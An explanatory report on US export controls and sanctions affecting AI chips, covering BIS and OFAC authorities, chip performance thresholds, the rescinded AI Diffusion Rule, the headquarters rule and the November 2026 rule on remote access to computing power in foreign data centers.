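# US export controls and sanctions as levers over AI chips and frontier AI: the Bureau of Industry and Security, OFAC and the President

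## What export controls and sanctions are, and which agencies run them

Export controls are government rules that prohibit sending certain goods, software and technology abroad, or require permission to do so. Sanctions restrict dealings with certain people, companies or countries, whatever the dealings involve. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and administers US export controls on items with both civilian and military uses. The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers US economic sanctions.

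On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule controlling exports of the advanced computing chips used for modern artificial intelligence and of computers that contain them, according to its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). BIS has amended the rule repeatedly since. By the end of 2026, its regulations also covered many of the machines that make chips and the supply of chips to foreign data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

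### Why a few types of chip matter

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it, called model weights, until its outputs improve. Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have a very large number of weights, and training one takes an enormous amount of simple multiplication and addition. Much of that arithmetic can be done in parallel. A graphics processing unit (GPU), or a chip purpose-built for AI, performs thousands of multiplications at once, with fast memory close to the processor and fast links to neighboring chips. Developers typically put eight such chips in a server and connect thousands of servers into one cluster. The same hardware then runs the finished model. Every answer takes more arithmetic, so a company with many users still needs chips long after training ends.

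A developer without the best chips can use a larger number of weaker ones, at a cost in electricity, time and communication between chips. A control on the best chips therefore makes frontier AI slower and dearer to build, but it does not make it impossible. BIS gave its own reason for caring about computing power in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule it issued that November: models trained and run at this scale could support foreign military and intelligence work, from weapons development to cyber-espionage. (Following an executive order, BIS writes "Super Intelligence" in that rule where most people write "artificial intelligence".)

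The United States has leverage over these chips because of how the industry divides the work. US companies, especially Nvidia, design most of the leading AI chips, using software that comes largely from US suppliers. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the chips and depends on equipment from a small number of firms in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. One Dutch company, ASML, is the only commercial supplier of the lithography machines that print the finest patterns. A chip shipped from a factory in Taiwan to a customer in Asia can thus depend on US technology at several steps without ever entering the United States.

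The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), run by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), apply to anything "subject to the EAR", a term that BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines broadly. It covers everything physically in the United States and everything of US origin, wherever it is now. It also covers foreign-made goods that contain more than a set share of controlled US content. The threshold is 25 percent of the value for most destinations and 10 percent for a few, but for some items any amount is enough. Under the foreign direct product rule, the EAR also apply to certain foreign products with no US parts, if either the product or the major equipment in the plant that made it is the "direct product" of specified US technology or software. This rule lets BIS regulate a chip made in Taiwan. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements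 to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) took the same approach to chipmaking equipment.

BIS may require a license for any item subject to the EAR, but most such items can be exported without one. The US claim of legal authority over items abroad works largely because foreign manufacturers want to keep their US customers, software and spare parts, and because allied governments go along with it.

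### Controls on items, sanctions on persons

Whether an export control applies depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it. Whether a sanction applies depends almost entirely on who the other party is. If OFAC has put a company on its list of Specially Designated Nationals (the SDN List), a US person may not sell it a server or a desk, lend it money or draw up its contracts.

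BIS also keeps a list of names, the Entity List, and newspapers tend to call both lists blacklists. On November 23, 2026, BIS added Megaspeed International, a data center company in Singapore, and six other firms in Southeast Asia. The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* reported that anyone who wants to send these firms an item subject to the EAR now needs a license, which BIS will generally refuse. That is a severe restriction for a business that runs on US chips, but it covers only the flow of items. Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal* pointed out that the listing does not ban all commerce with the seven firms. A US landlord could still rent an office to one of them, which would be unlawful if the tenant were on the SDN List.

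As a rough guide, BIS controls what a foreign party can get, and OFAC controls whether Americans can deal with that party at all. Their powers overlap, however. OFAC's embargoes on whole countries include restrictions on exports, and BIS can restrict some conduct of US persons, such as support for a foreign intelligence service, even when no item is transferred.

BIS and OFAC work under different statutes. BIS relies on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), a permanent law that deals mostly with items and doesn't require an emergency. Its central provision, *Authority of the President* in the U.S. Code, covers the movement of items subject to US jurisdiction, whether by Americans or foreigners, and certain activities of US persons connected with weapons and with foreign military, security or intelligence services. OFAC relies mostly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act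 (IEEPA). Before using IEEPA, the President must declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad, and the emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it. He can then freeze property and forbid a very wide range of transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, including payments, loans and services.

The two laws are linked. While an older export statute was lapsed from 2001 until 2018, presidents used an IEEPA emergency to keep BIS's regulations in force. Another section of the U.S. Code also generally bars BIS from using ECRA to control what IEEPA exempts, including personal communications and informational materials.

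### The agencies

BIS drafts the EAR, keeps the list of controlled items and the Entity List, issues licenses and employs its own investigators. OFAC drafts the sanctions regulations, decides whom to put on the SDN List and licenses exceptions. The State Department reviews BIS license applications for their effect on foreign policy, the Defense Department reviews them for military risk, and the Energy Department reviews them with particular attention to nuclear uses. State also runs a separate system of controls on arms exports, and Energy separately controls exports of nuclear technology. The Justice Department prosecutes people who willfully break export controls or sanctions. The National Security Council coordinates all these departments for the President and brings him their disagreements.

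The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is formally responsible for rules on chip exports. But in its press release on the November 2026 rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies do not usually disclaim authorship of their own regulations. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale interpreted the wording as a sign that the agencies had disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

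### The vocabulary of licensing

An *export* is a shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States in any manner. The definition in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Export* also covers the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. This is called a *deemed export*, and BIS treats it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a chip company in California shows controlled design technology to an engineer who is a Chinese citizen, it has, under this rule, exported that technology to China.

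A *reexport* is a shipment from one foreign country to another. An *in-country transfer* is a change of end user or end use within a single foreign country. Selling a server to another firm in the same foreign country is an in-country transfer, even if the server never moves.

A *license requirement* bars a transaction unless the agency permits it. The *licensing policy* sets how readily the agency gives that permission. Under a *presumption of denial*, the applicant should expect a refusal unless it can show why its case is different. Under *case-by-case review*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and the reviewing departments weigh the facts without that presumption. A government can loosen or tighten a control a great deal by changing only the licensing policy. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips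 for China and Macau from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Sellers still needed a license, but their chance of getting one had changed.

BIS often makes these changes by *interim final rule*, which has full legal force before the public has commented on it. The November 2026 rule took effect on November 19, three days after BIS filed it, while the comment period runs until January 19, 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

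BIS can act more quickly still with an *is-informed letter*, which tells a particular company that it needs a license for specified items without changing the published rules. For foreign-made items, BIS allows only two senior officials to give or order such a notice. They may give it orally if a written version follows within two working days.

### One server on its way to Malaysia

Suppose that in December 2026 a US company sells a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips to a data center in Malaysia. Malaysia and its neighbors became some of the leading importers of AI chips as BIS tightened its controls on China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes much of this growth to data centers built to rent computing power to Chinese companies.

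The seller first checks whether the chips are powerful enough to be controlled, as H200s are, and then checks the destination. Until November 2026, shipping to Malaysia did not by itself require a license. US rules already required one for about 40 countries, and the new rule added five, including Malaysia, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). An exception covers recipients that are headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, as long as the seller files reports. The same server might therefore need a license if it goes to a Malaysian operator but not if it goes to a US cloud company in Malaysia.

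The seller next checks who the buyer is. Country Group D:5 is BIS's list of countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. If the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these countries or in Macau, the seller needs a license wherever the server is going (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). The seller also has to search the Entity List, where three of the firms added in November are based in Malaysia. A committee that includes Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and the Treasury chooses the names on that list. Finally, the seller has to search OFAC's SDN List. A match there stops the sale, and a BIS license would not override OFAC's prohibition.

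The seller then has to ask about the buyer's own customers. It needs a license if it knows that the server is for a data center that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies from D:5 countries or Macau. That amount equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch figure cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The limit applies to the total computing power the data center supplies to such customers, so a server with eight chips, about one percent of the limit, can need a license because of some ninety other servers that the seller has never seen. BIS expects the seller to keep records of how the data center vets its customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a data center's refusal to give enough information as a red flag, which the seller must resolve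 before shipping.

If the seller applies for a license, the Departments of State, Defense and Energy can review the application alongside BIS, and any of them can object or ask for conditions. If the seller believes it needs no license, BIS could still step in by informing it that this shipment carries an unacceptable risk. At the port, customs officers and BIS agents can hold the server. If BIS changes the rules while the server is at sea, the outcome depends on whether the new rule exempts goods in transit. The November rule exempted them, subject to conditions, if the shipment was completed within 30 days.

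The server remains under US jurisdiction after it arrives in Malaysia. Sending it on to Thailand or China would be a reexport, and selling it to another Malaysian firm would be an in-country transfer. Under the November rule, giving Chinese customers its computing power beyond the threshold would also be an in-country transfer, even if the server stayed in place. The data center's owner or operator would then have to obtain the license, even if it took no part in the original sale. Malaysia itself has required a license for exports of advanced AI chips of US origin since July 2025. A former BIS official quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *New Malaysian Controls Could Convince US to Loosen AI Chip Curbs* (2025) thought this might lead the US to exempt Malaysia from future rules, but it did not, and sixteen months later BIS named Malaysia as one of its five diversion risks.

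If the server goes missing, BIS investigators can demand records from the seller and the Justice Department can open a criminal case. In the Megaspeed case, US authorities began looking into the company in 2024, and Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to a joint statement by Commerce and Justice summarized in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month, and Justice later took the lead in the criminal investigation. BIS did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until November 2026, citing a significant risk of diversion, which is a lower standard than proof. Alibaba, the Chinese company that owns one of the seven listed firms, denies that its subsidiary diverted any controlled chips.

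## How BIS decides which chips need a license

BIS sorts the goods it controls into numbered entries on its Commerce Control List, and an exporter starts by finding the entry that fits its product. The most important entries for AI are 3A090, which covers chips, and 4A090, which covers computers and circuit boards that contain them. The 3 stands for electronics, the 4 for computers and the A for physical goods. Within 3A090, paragraph .a covers the most powerful processors, .b covers less powerful ones, and .c covers a type of memory. Other entries cover the related software and technology. AI servers usually encrypt data too, and encryption products have their own entries, so BIS added ".z" paragraphs to those entries for goods that also meet the chip criteria. Otherwise a seller could classify an AI server as an encryption device and ship it under milder rules.

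Most of the chip controls are in *Regional stability*, a section of the eCFR, the government's online text of federal regulations. As of June 2026, that section excluded deemed exports, which are releases of technology to foreign nationals inside the United States. A chip company in California could therefore share its AI chip designs with a Chinese engineer on its staff without needing a license under that section.

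### Measuring a chip

Most of the work in a neural network consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. Data sheets count each such step as two operations. To get a chip's total processing performance (TPP), BIS takes the highest number of these operations the chip could in theory perform per second, in trillions, and multiplies it by the length in bits of the numbers involved:

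TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. With 8-bit numbers it performs about twice as many operations, so the TPP is almost the same. Multiplying by bit length therefore stops a seller from lowering the score by quoting a different number format. TPP does not measure how much memory the chip has or how quickly the chip can read it.

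In October 2022, BIS controlled a chip if it scored at least 4,800 on this measure and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. BIS included the second condition because chips in a training cluster constantly share results. The thresholds were just low enough to cover Nvidia's A100, which was already on sale and was the company's leading data center chip until the H100. The A100 had a score of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS justified the controls by citing China's use of such chips in weapons design, including nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and in the surveillance of its citizens.

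Nvidia then made two chips that it could legally sell in China, the A800 and the H800. They kept the arithmetic speed of the A100 and the H100, but Nvidia cut the link speed to 400 gigabytes per second. A developer could make up for much of the slower link by arranging the work so that the chips communicated less. BIS (2025) later acknowledged, in the preamble to a January 2025 rule on chip factories, that it had learned of additional chips with "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those it had controlled in 2022.

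### Performance density and the H20

With BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), published that October, the agency dropped the link-speed condition. Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now fell under paragraph .a, which caught the A800 and the H800. BIS also introduced a second measure:

Performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimeters

The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits, and only dies made with relatively modern transistors count toward the area. The H100's die measures about 814 square millimeters, which gives a performance density of about 19.4. Under the 2023 rule, a data center chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also falls under paragraph .a if its density is at least 5.92.

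The density test is meant to stop sellers from splitting a powerful chip into small ones. Suppose a designer cut the H100 into eight equal pieces. Each would have a TPP of about 1,980, far below 4,800, and a buyer could order eight times as many. But each piece would also have an eighth of the area, so its density would remain 19.4 and it would still need a license. The designer would have to cut the chip into ten pieces to get each one's TPP below 1,600, and connecting so many small chips reduces speed and uses more electricity.

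Paragraph .b covers a lower band of data center chips, those with either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Nvidia designed its next chip for China, the H20, to fall outside both sets of limits. The H20 performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 2,370. At 150 trillion, its TPP would have reached 2,400 and it would have needed a license. Analysts generally take the H20 to be an H100 die with most of its arithmetic disabled, which would make its density about 2.9. That estimate is less certain, but the density stays under 3.2 as long as the die is larger than about 740 square millimeters.

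| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Link speed (GB per second) | Performance density | Above the October 2022 thresholds? | Above the October 2023 thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
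| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | about 2.9 | No | No |

The thresholds did limit the chips Chinese buyers could get. The H800 had all of the H100's arithmetic speed, while the H20 had about 15 percent of it, though it probably used the same amount of silicon. That made the H20 much less useful for training. Arithmetic speed matters less for running a finished model, because a chip that generates text often spends more time fetching the model's weights from memory than calculating. The H20 could read its memory faster than the H100, but neither of BIS's measures took memory speed into account. In April 2025 the government restricted the H20 through an is-informed letter to Nvidia, without changing the thresholds.

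By then BIS had started to control memory itself. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips placed right beside the processor and joined to it by a very large number of connections. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) added HBM to paragraph .c if it transfers more than two gigabytes per second for each square millimeter of its area. The HBM then in production exceeded that threshold. Sending such memory to Macau or a D:5 country requires a license.

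The HBM control targeted Chinese companies' efforts to build their own AI processors, for which they need separate HBM. BIS had written the earlier thresholds mainly to keep finished US-designed chips out of China. Memory already packaged with a processor follows the processor's classification, so for a few months a Chinese buyer could import an H20 with its HBM attached but not the same memory on its own.

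### Chips made outside the United States

For AI chips made abroad, the foreign direct product rule has two parts. One requires the chip to meet the criteria of 3A090 or a related entry and have the required link to US technology or software. In 2025, BIS wrote that it is "extremely challenging" to exceed the chip thresholds without US technology, software and tools, so the most advanced chips will usually have that link.

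Whether a chip needs a license also depends on where it is going. In 2022 the destination restriction applied mainly to China. In October 2023, BIS extended the license requirement to country groups D:1 (national security), D:4 (missile proliferation) and D:5, except for countries that are also in A:5 or A:6, its groups of closer partners. In January 2025 it extended the foreign direct product rule for these chips worldwide, and Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule kept this scope. A chip made in Taiwan for a German company is therefore subject to the EAR even if the sale needs no license, and BIS's rules still apply if the company later resells the chip to a buyer in China.

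A stricter version applies to named companies. In October 2023, BIS added 13 Chinese developers of advanced chips to the Entity List and also required licenses for certain foreign-made items sent to them. A foundry making chips for these companies could not avoid the requirement just by keeping the chips' performance below the 3A090 thresholds.

The rules also cover some chip designs that leave China. Under the eCFR text as of June 2026, a Chinese company that uses US software to design a chip meeting the 3A090 criteria needs a license to send the production files to a factory abroad, unless the factory is in a partner country in group A:5 or A:6.

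BIS sometimes does not require a license where an ally has its own controls. Some chipmaking machines need a license to go to China even when a foreign company makes them abroad, but the June 2026 text exempted shipments from listed countries and from countries with equivalent controls. The exemption does not cover a shipper whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau.

### What a foundry has to assume

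A foundry makes chips to other companies' designs and may not know how powerful those chips are. TPP depends on the design, and BIS noted that contracts can forbid a foundry to analyze a customer's design file. Even a foundry that has the file may struggle to work out the chip's performance. The customer may also have a different company package the chip, which means mounting one or more dies and their connections into a finished component. Several modest dies can end up in one package that exceeds the thresholds.

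Until 2025, BIS relied mainly on warning signs. If a chip would have more than 50 billion transistors and HBM, the foundry had to inquire further, whatever the customer claimed about the chip's performance. BIS concluded that this was too lenient because chips with fewer transistors could also meet the 3A090 criteria, and because it had seen Chinese and other buyers order through intermediaries and shell companies.

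Since January 2025, BIS has required foundries and packagers to presume that any logic chip now made with roughly 16-nanometer or finer technology is a 3A090.a chip for data centers and needs a license, unless one of several exceptions applies. BIS chose tests that a factory can carry out. The foundry knows which manufacturing process it uses, and it can check the transistor count with the packager.

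A foundry's simplest option is to work with a trusted designer. BIS publishes a list of approved designers, and the foundry may accept their classification of a chip. BIS also recognizes "authorized" designers, which must have their headquarters in Taiwan or in country groups A:1 or A:5, have no location or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, and agree to give the foundry information that the foundry passes on to BIS. Under the January 2025 text, such designers qualified without an application until April 13, 2026. After that they had to apply for approved status, and they lost their authorization 180 days after applying.

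For other designers, the foundry could rely on a transistor count, usually below 30 billion, if it packaged the chip itself outside China and the other D:5 countries, or if an approved packager vouched for the count. These alternatives mattered to companies that design ordinary chips, such as those for phones or cars, and otherwise have no reason to deal with BIS.

In November 2026, BIS narrowed the alternatives for designers in countries that face a license requirement for AI chips. BIS explained in the rule that it wanted oversight of companies that use advanced factories in third countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) predicts immediate disruption, particularly for Israeli designers, unless BIS has already approved them. Israel has a large chip design industry but is outside the country groups whose companies can be authorized. A control meant to stop disguised orders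 from China can therefore delay designers with no Chinese connection, and the length of the delay will depend largely on how quickly BIS processes applications for approval.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

Three days before the foundry rule took effect, the outgoing Biden administration released a much broader one, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It required a license to send 3A090.a chips, or computers containing them, to any country, and sorted countries into three tiers.

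Buyers in 18 close allies could generally get chips without an individual license. China and the other D:5 countries, along with Macau, faced a presumption of denial. The rest of the world, including Poland, Switzerland and India, received allocations of computing power. The standard allocation was 790 million TPP per country through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Small orders did not count toward it. Under an exception for low processing performance, a single buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s.

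A company could get more chips by meeting security standards and joining a program for trusted data center operators. Large operators from the United States or the allied countries could build data centers in many countries under one authorization. But they had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in top-tier countries and could place no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the program as offering access to large clusters of chips in return for safety and security measures. The rule also controlled the weights of some advanced AI models.

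Supporters saw the rule as addressing a weakness in controls aimed only at China. If most countries are exempt, licensing by destination does little to stop a Chinese company from ordering chips through one of them or renting chips there. A worldwide requirement would also have given the US government a say in where the largest data centers were built. Critics objected that the rule rationed chips to friendly countries that had diverted none, gave those countries a reason to look for other suppliers, and made much ordinary trade depend on licenses. Morrison Foerster reports that both industry and US partners protested.

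Exporters were due to start complying with most of the rule on May 15, 2025. On May 13, the Trump administration's BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, but the text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. According to the eCFR, the published regulations still required a company to get a license to send an H100 to Canada in June 2026.

The rule of November 19, 2026 made the rescission formal. It removed the worldwide license requirement, the control on model weights, the low-performance exception and the program for trusted data centers. It kept the foreign direct product rule's worldwide scope, which also dated from January 2025, and an exception for chip manufacturing.

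### Chinese companies outside China

Leaving the Diffusion Rule on the books without enforcing it caused trouble for an older control, the headquarters rule. A Chinese company can easily avoid a license requirement based only on destination by setting up a subsidiary in Singapore and having the chips delivered there. In November 2023, BIS therefore began to consider where the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, as well as where the chips are going. According to *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, this rule initially covered both the .a and the .b chips.

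The Diffusion Rule moved the existing license requirement for the .a chips into a new worldwide one. A separate requirement for Chinese subsidiaries was unnecessary if every foreign buyer needed a license. But when BIS announced that it would not enforce the worldwide requirement, exporters could ask whether it had also suspended the older control.

On May 29, 2026, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington. The memo accused the administration of leaving Chinese companies with unrestricted access to the most advanced chips, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). On Sunday, May 31, BIS issued guidance that companies "must continue to obtain an export license" for buyers with a Chinese parent. BIS says this requirement had applied without interruption since November 2023.

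Some officials apparently disagreed. Tech Times, citing Bloomberg, describes a dispute within the administration over whether its own policy had opened a gap, and whether companies had used it, as alleged, to ship Nvidia's Blackwell chips to firms with Chinese links in Malaysia and Singapore. Tech Times puts the possible gap at nearly 18 months, but only about 12 and a half months passed between the May 2025 announcement and the guidance.

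BIS has the better case on the wording of the regulations. The worldwide requirement was still law, and it covered a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia like any other foreign buyer. It is also hard to believe that BIS meant to exempt these sales, because it had left the headquarters rule for the weaker .b chips unchanged. If the sales had been exempt, a Chinese subsidiary would have needed a license for the weaker chips but not for the stronger ones.

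The exporters' best argument is that they lacked fair notice. As written, the worldwide requirement applied equally to a Chinese subsidiary and a French bank, but BIS had said publicly that it would not enforce it against the bank. Sellers had to work out from announcements which buyers that promise covered. BIS could have avoided the dispute by restoring the 2023 wording in May 2025.

In the preamble to its November 2026 rule, BIS maintained that the headquarters rule had never been limited to the companies that receive or use the chips. BIS argued that it also covers a sale if a Chinese company buys the chips, directly or indirectly, or will use more than half of a data center's computing power remotely. Holland & Knight notes that BIS advised companies that had violated the requirement under this reading to disclose the violation voluntarily. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about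 earlier data center deals "contestable". If BIS is right, some sales that companies thought were lawful violated the headquarters rule when they were made, even though they came before the November rule's separate control on data centers that rent computing power to Chinese customers.

### Where the destination alone requires a license

The November rule replaced the worldwide license requirement with one limited to listed destinations. It restored the requirement for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, again with exceptions for closer partners, and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS cites the risk of diversion, in which chips sold to a buyer in one of these countries end up with someone who could not have bought them lawfully.

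In the five added countries, the exclusion for US-headquartered recipients depends on a company's nationality, not its security, so even a Singaporean operator with an excellent security record needs a license. US operators may well be easier for the US government to supervise, but the rule also gives them a commercial advantage in some of the fastest-growing data center markets.

The list can grow quickly. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the Secretary of Commerce may designate more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. BIS also warned governments that tolerate evasion of the rule that they could face import restrictions or a worse position in the US export control system. Compared with the Diffusion Rule, the interim final rule leaves far more countries free of license requirements and sets no fixed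 allocation. It also gives governments less certainty, because a country that needs no license today can be added to the list without changing its own laws.

Holland & Knight lists the United Arab Emirates (UAE) among the destinations that need a license under the November rule, while Morrison Foerster names only the other five as additions. A rule that BIS had issued in July explains most of the difference. Until then, the UAE was in group D:4, so AI chips going there needed a license. The July rule moved the country to A:5, a group of close partners, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). BIS said the change reflected the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its commitments to protect US technology, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

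Membership in A:5 would normally have ended the chip license requirement for the UAE, but BIS kept it for the UAE by name, except for recipients it has approved. That requirement was already in place when BIS added the other five countries. For the .a chips, however, the July rule had relied on the worldwide requirement that BIS deleted in November. The control on those chips now depends on the amended section, which Holland & Knight reads as requiring a license for the UAE except for preapproved entities. On that reading, an H100 going to an ordinary company in the UAE still needs a license, and the general exclusion for US companies in the five countries does not remove that requirement. To be exempt, a US company has to be on the UAE list or belong to a company that is.

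As published in July, the list covers UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies. It also covers eight US companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) and their subsidiaries. The only Emirati companies on it are the AI group G42 and its affiliate Core42. Their approval expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If they have not become US companies by then, they will have to apply to keep it.

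Other companies can ask to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The July rule gives the Defense and Energy Departments no role in that decision, though they can review ordinary license applications. Once BIS has listed a company, the company can buy AI chips without an individual license unless a separate control on the end user or end use applies.

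## When renting computing power abroad needs a license

Remote access is the use of chips in someone else's data center over a network. When a Chinese AI company rents H100s in a Malaysian data center, for example, its engineers log in from Beijing, upload their data and training program, and download the results. The chips stay in Malaysia, along with the software and technology that run them, so the company never takes possession of anything BIS controls.

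For many years BIS accepted that such a rental was not an export. In a January 2009 advisory opinion, which it reaffirmed in 2014, BIS concluded that providing computing capacity is not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted by WilmerHale. BIS took a similar view of companies that let foreigners use software on a US server, as long as the users could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology. Cloud companies have built their compliance systems on this understanding for nearly twenty years, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

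The advice covered the service but not the chips. An H100 in Malaysia remains subject to the EAR, so BIS can attach conditions to its sale. BIS's January 2026 rule on chips for China made licenses depend partly on the buyer screening its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access (Federal Register, 2026). BIS can impose such a condition without showing that renting is an export, because the buyer accepts it in return for the license. But it can do this only when the seller needs a license.

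### The words "for an entity"

The headquarters rule, which BIS added to section 744.23 of the EAR in October 2023, requires a license to export AI chips "for an entity" that has its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. "For" is broader than "to". If a company in Beijing buys servers and has them delivered to a warehouse in Singapore, the servers are plainly for that company. Servers that a Malaysian operator buys and rents to a Chinese company are less obviously "for" the Chinese company.

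National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* notes that the 2023 rule did not expressly cover the second arrangement. BIS seems to have considered at least part of the matter unsettled, because it asked the public for views on access to computing power through "infrastructure as a service" providers, companies that rent out servers. SIIA (2024), a software industry association, responded in its comments on the rule. Chinese companies kept renting, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes cloud access as a path of least resistance around the controls on shipping chips.

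### What section 744.24 requires

BIS addressed these rentals in section 744.24, which took effect on November 19, 2026. The section requires a license to export, reexport or transfer AI chips, or computers that contain them, if the party knows that they are going to a foreign data center that gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP (the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved). It covers companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. The section does not ban the rentals. BIS reviews license applications case by case, and sellers cannot use the license exceptions that apply to some other exports.

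The license requirement applies to data centers in any foreign country, whatever the operator's nationality. Even a US cloud company, which can otherwise bring H100s into Malaysia without a license, needs one if it will rent more than the threshold amount of computing power there to Chinese customers. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* points out that section 744.24 doesn't cover data centers inside the United States, because their chips haven't been exported. A Chinese company can therefore rent a thousand H100s in Virginia without triggering the section, but renting them in Malaysia would trigger it.

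Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, so a seller cannot protect itself by avoiding questions. Its records of the data center's customer checks must show whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau owns or controls those customers, directly or indirectly. BIS wants to prevent Chinese companies from escaping the rule by restructuring or spinning off businesses.

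The license requirement refers to headquarters and ultimate parents, while BIS's note on customer checks also refers to control. The difference could matter for a startup with its headquarters in Singapore, no parent company, and a controlling shareholder who lives in Shanghai. Holland & Knight reads the note as a broad interpretation of "ultimate parent". Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) goes further and counts companies owned or controlled by individuals in these countries as covered. A seller that relies on the narrower wording and treats the startup as Singaporean takes a risk.

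A seller that ships without a license must also tell the buyer that switching to the restricted use later will require BIS's permission. This notice gives BIS evidence against an operator that claims not to have known the rule. It is unclear how often BIS could detect such a switch, since it would have to learn who was using servers in another country.

BIS made one exception. WilmerHale explains that a seller needs no license under this section if the rented chips run only a "commercial recommender system" and the seller files a report with BIS. Online shops and social media companies use such systems to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. BIS excluded any system that generates new content. Under this exception, a Chinese retailer could rent several thousand H100s in Japan to choose which products to show each shopper, but it could not use any of them for a chatbot that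 writes product advice.

### Counting the chips

The H100's speed before rounding is 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. Dividing the threshold by that figure gives the number of chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data center can therefore provide 757 H100s to the covered companies, for a total of 11,984,824, without exceeding the threshold. One more chip brings the total to 12,000,656. It takes fewer of the newer chips to exceed the threshold. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200s or 223 of its B300s would do so.

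The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million H800 GPU-hours to train its V3 model in 2024. The H800 matches the H100's arithmetic speed, so 757 H100s could in principle do the same work in about five months. That does not include the experiments that precede a final training run, and the leading developers of 2026 use far larger clusters. The threshold would seriously hamper a company trying to train a frontier model in one foreign data center, but the company could still train smaller models and run finished ones. The threshold is still low compared with the standard BIS set in May 2025, when it advised exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts. Running 758 H100s takes roughly one megawatt.

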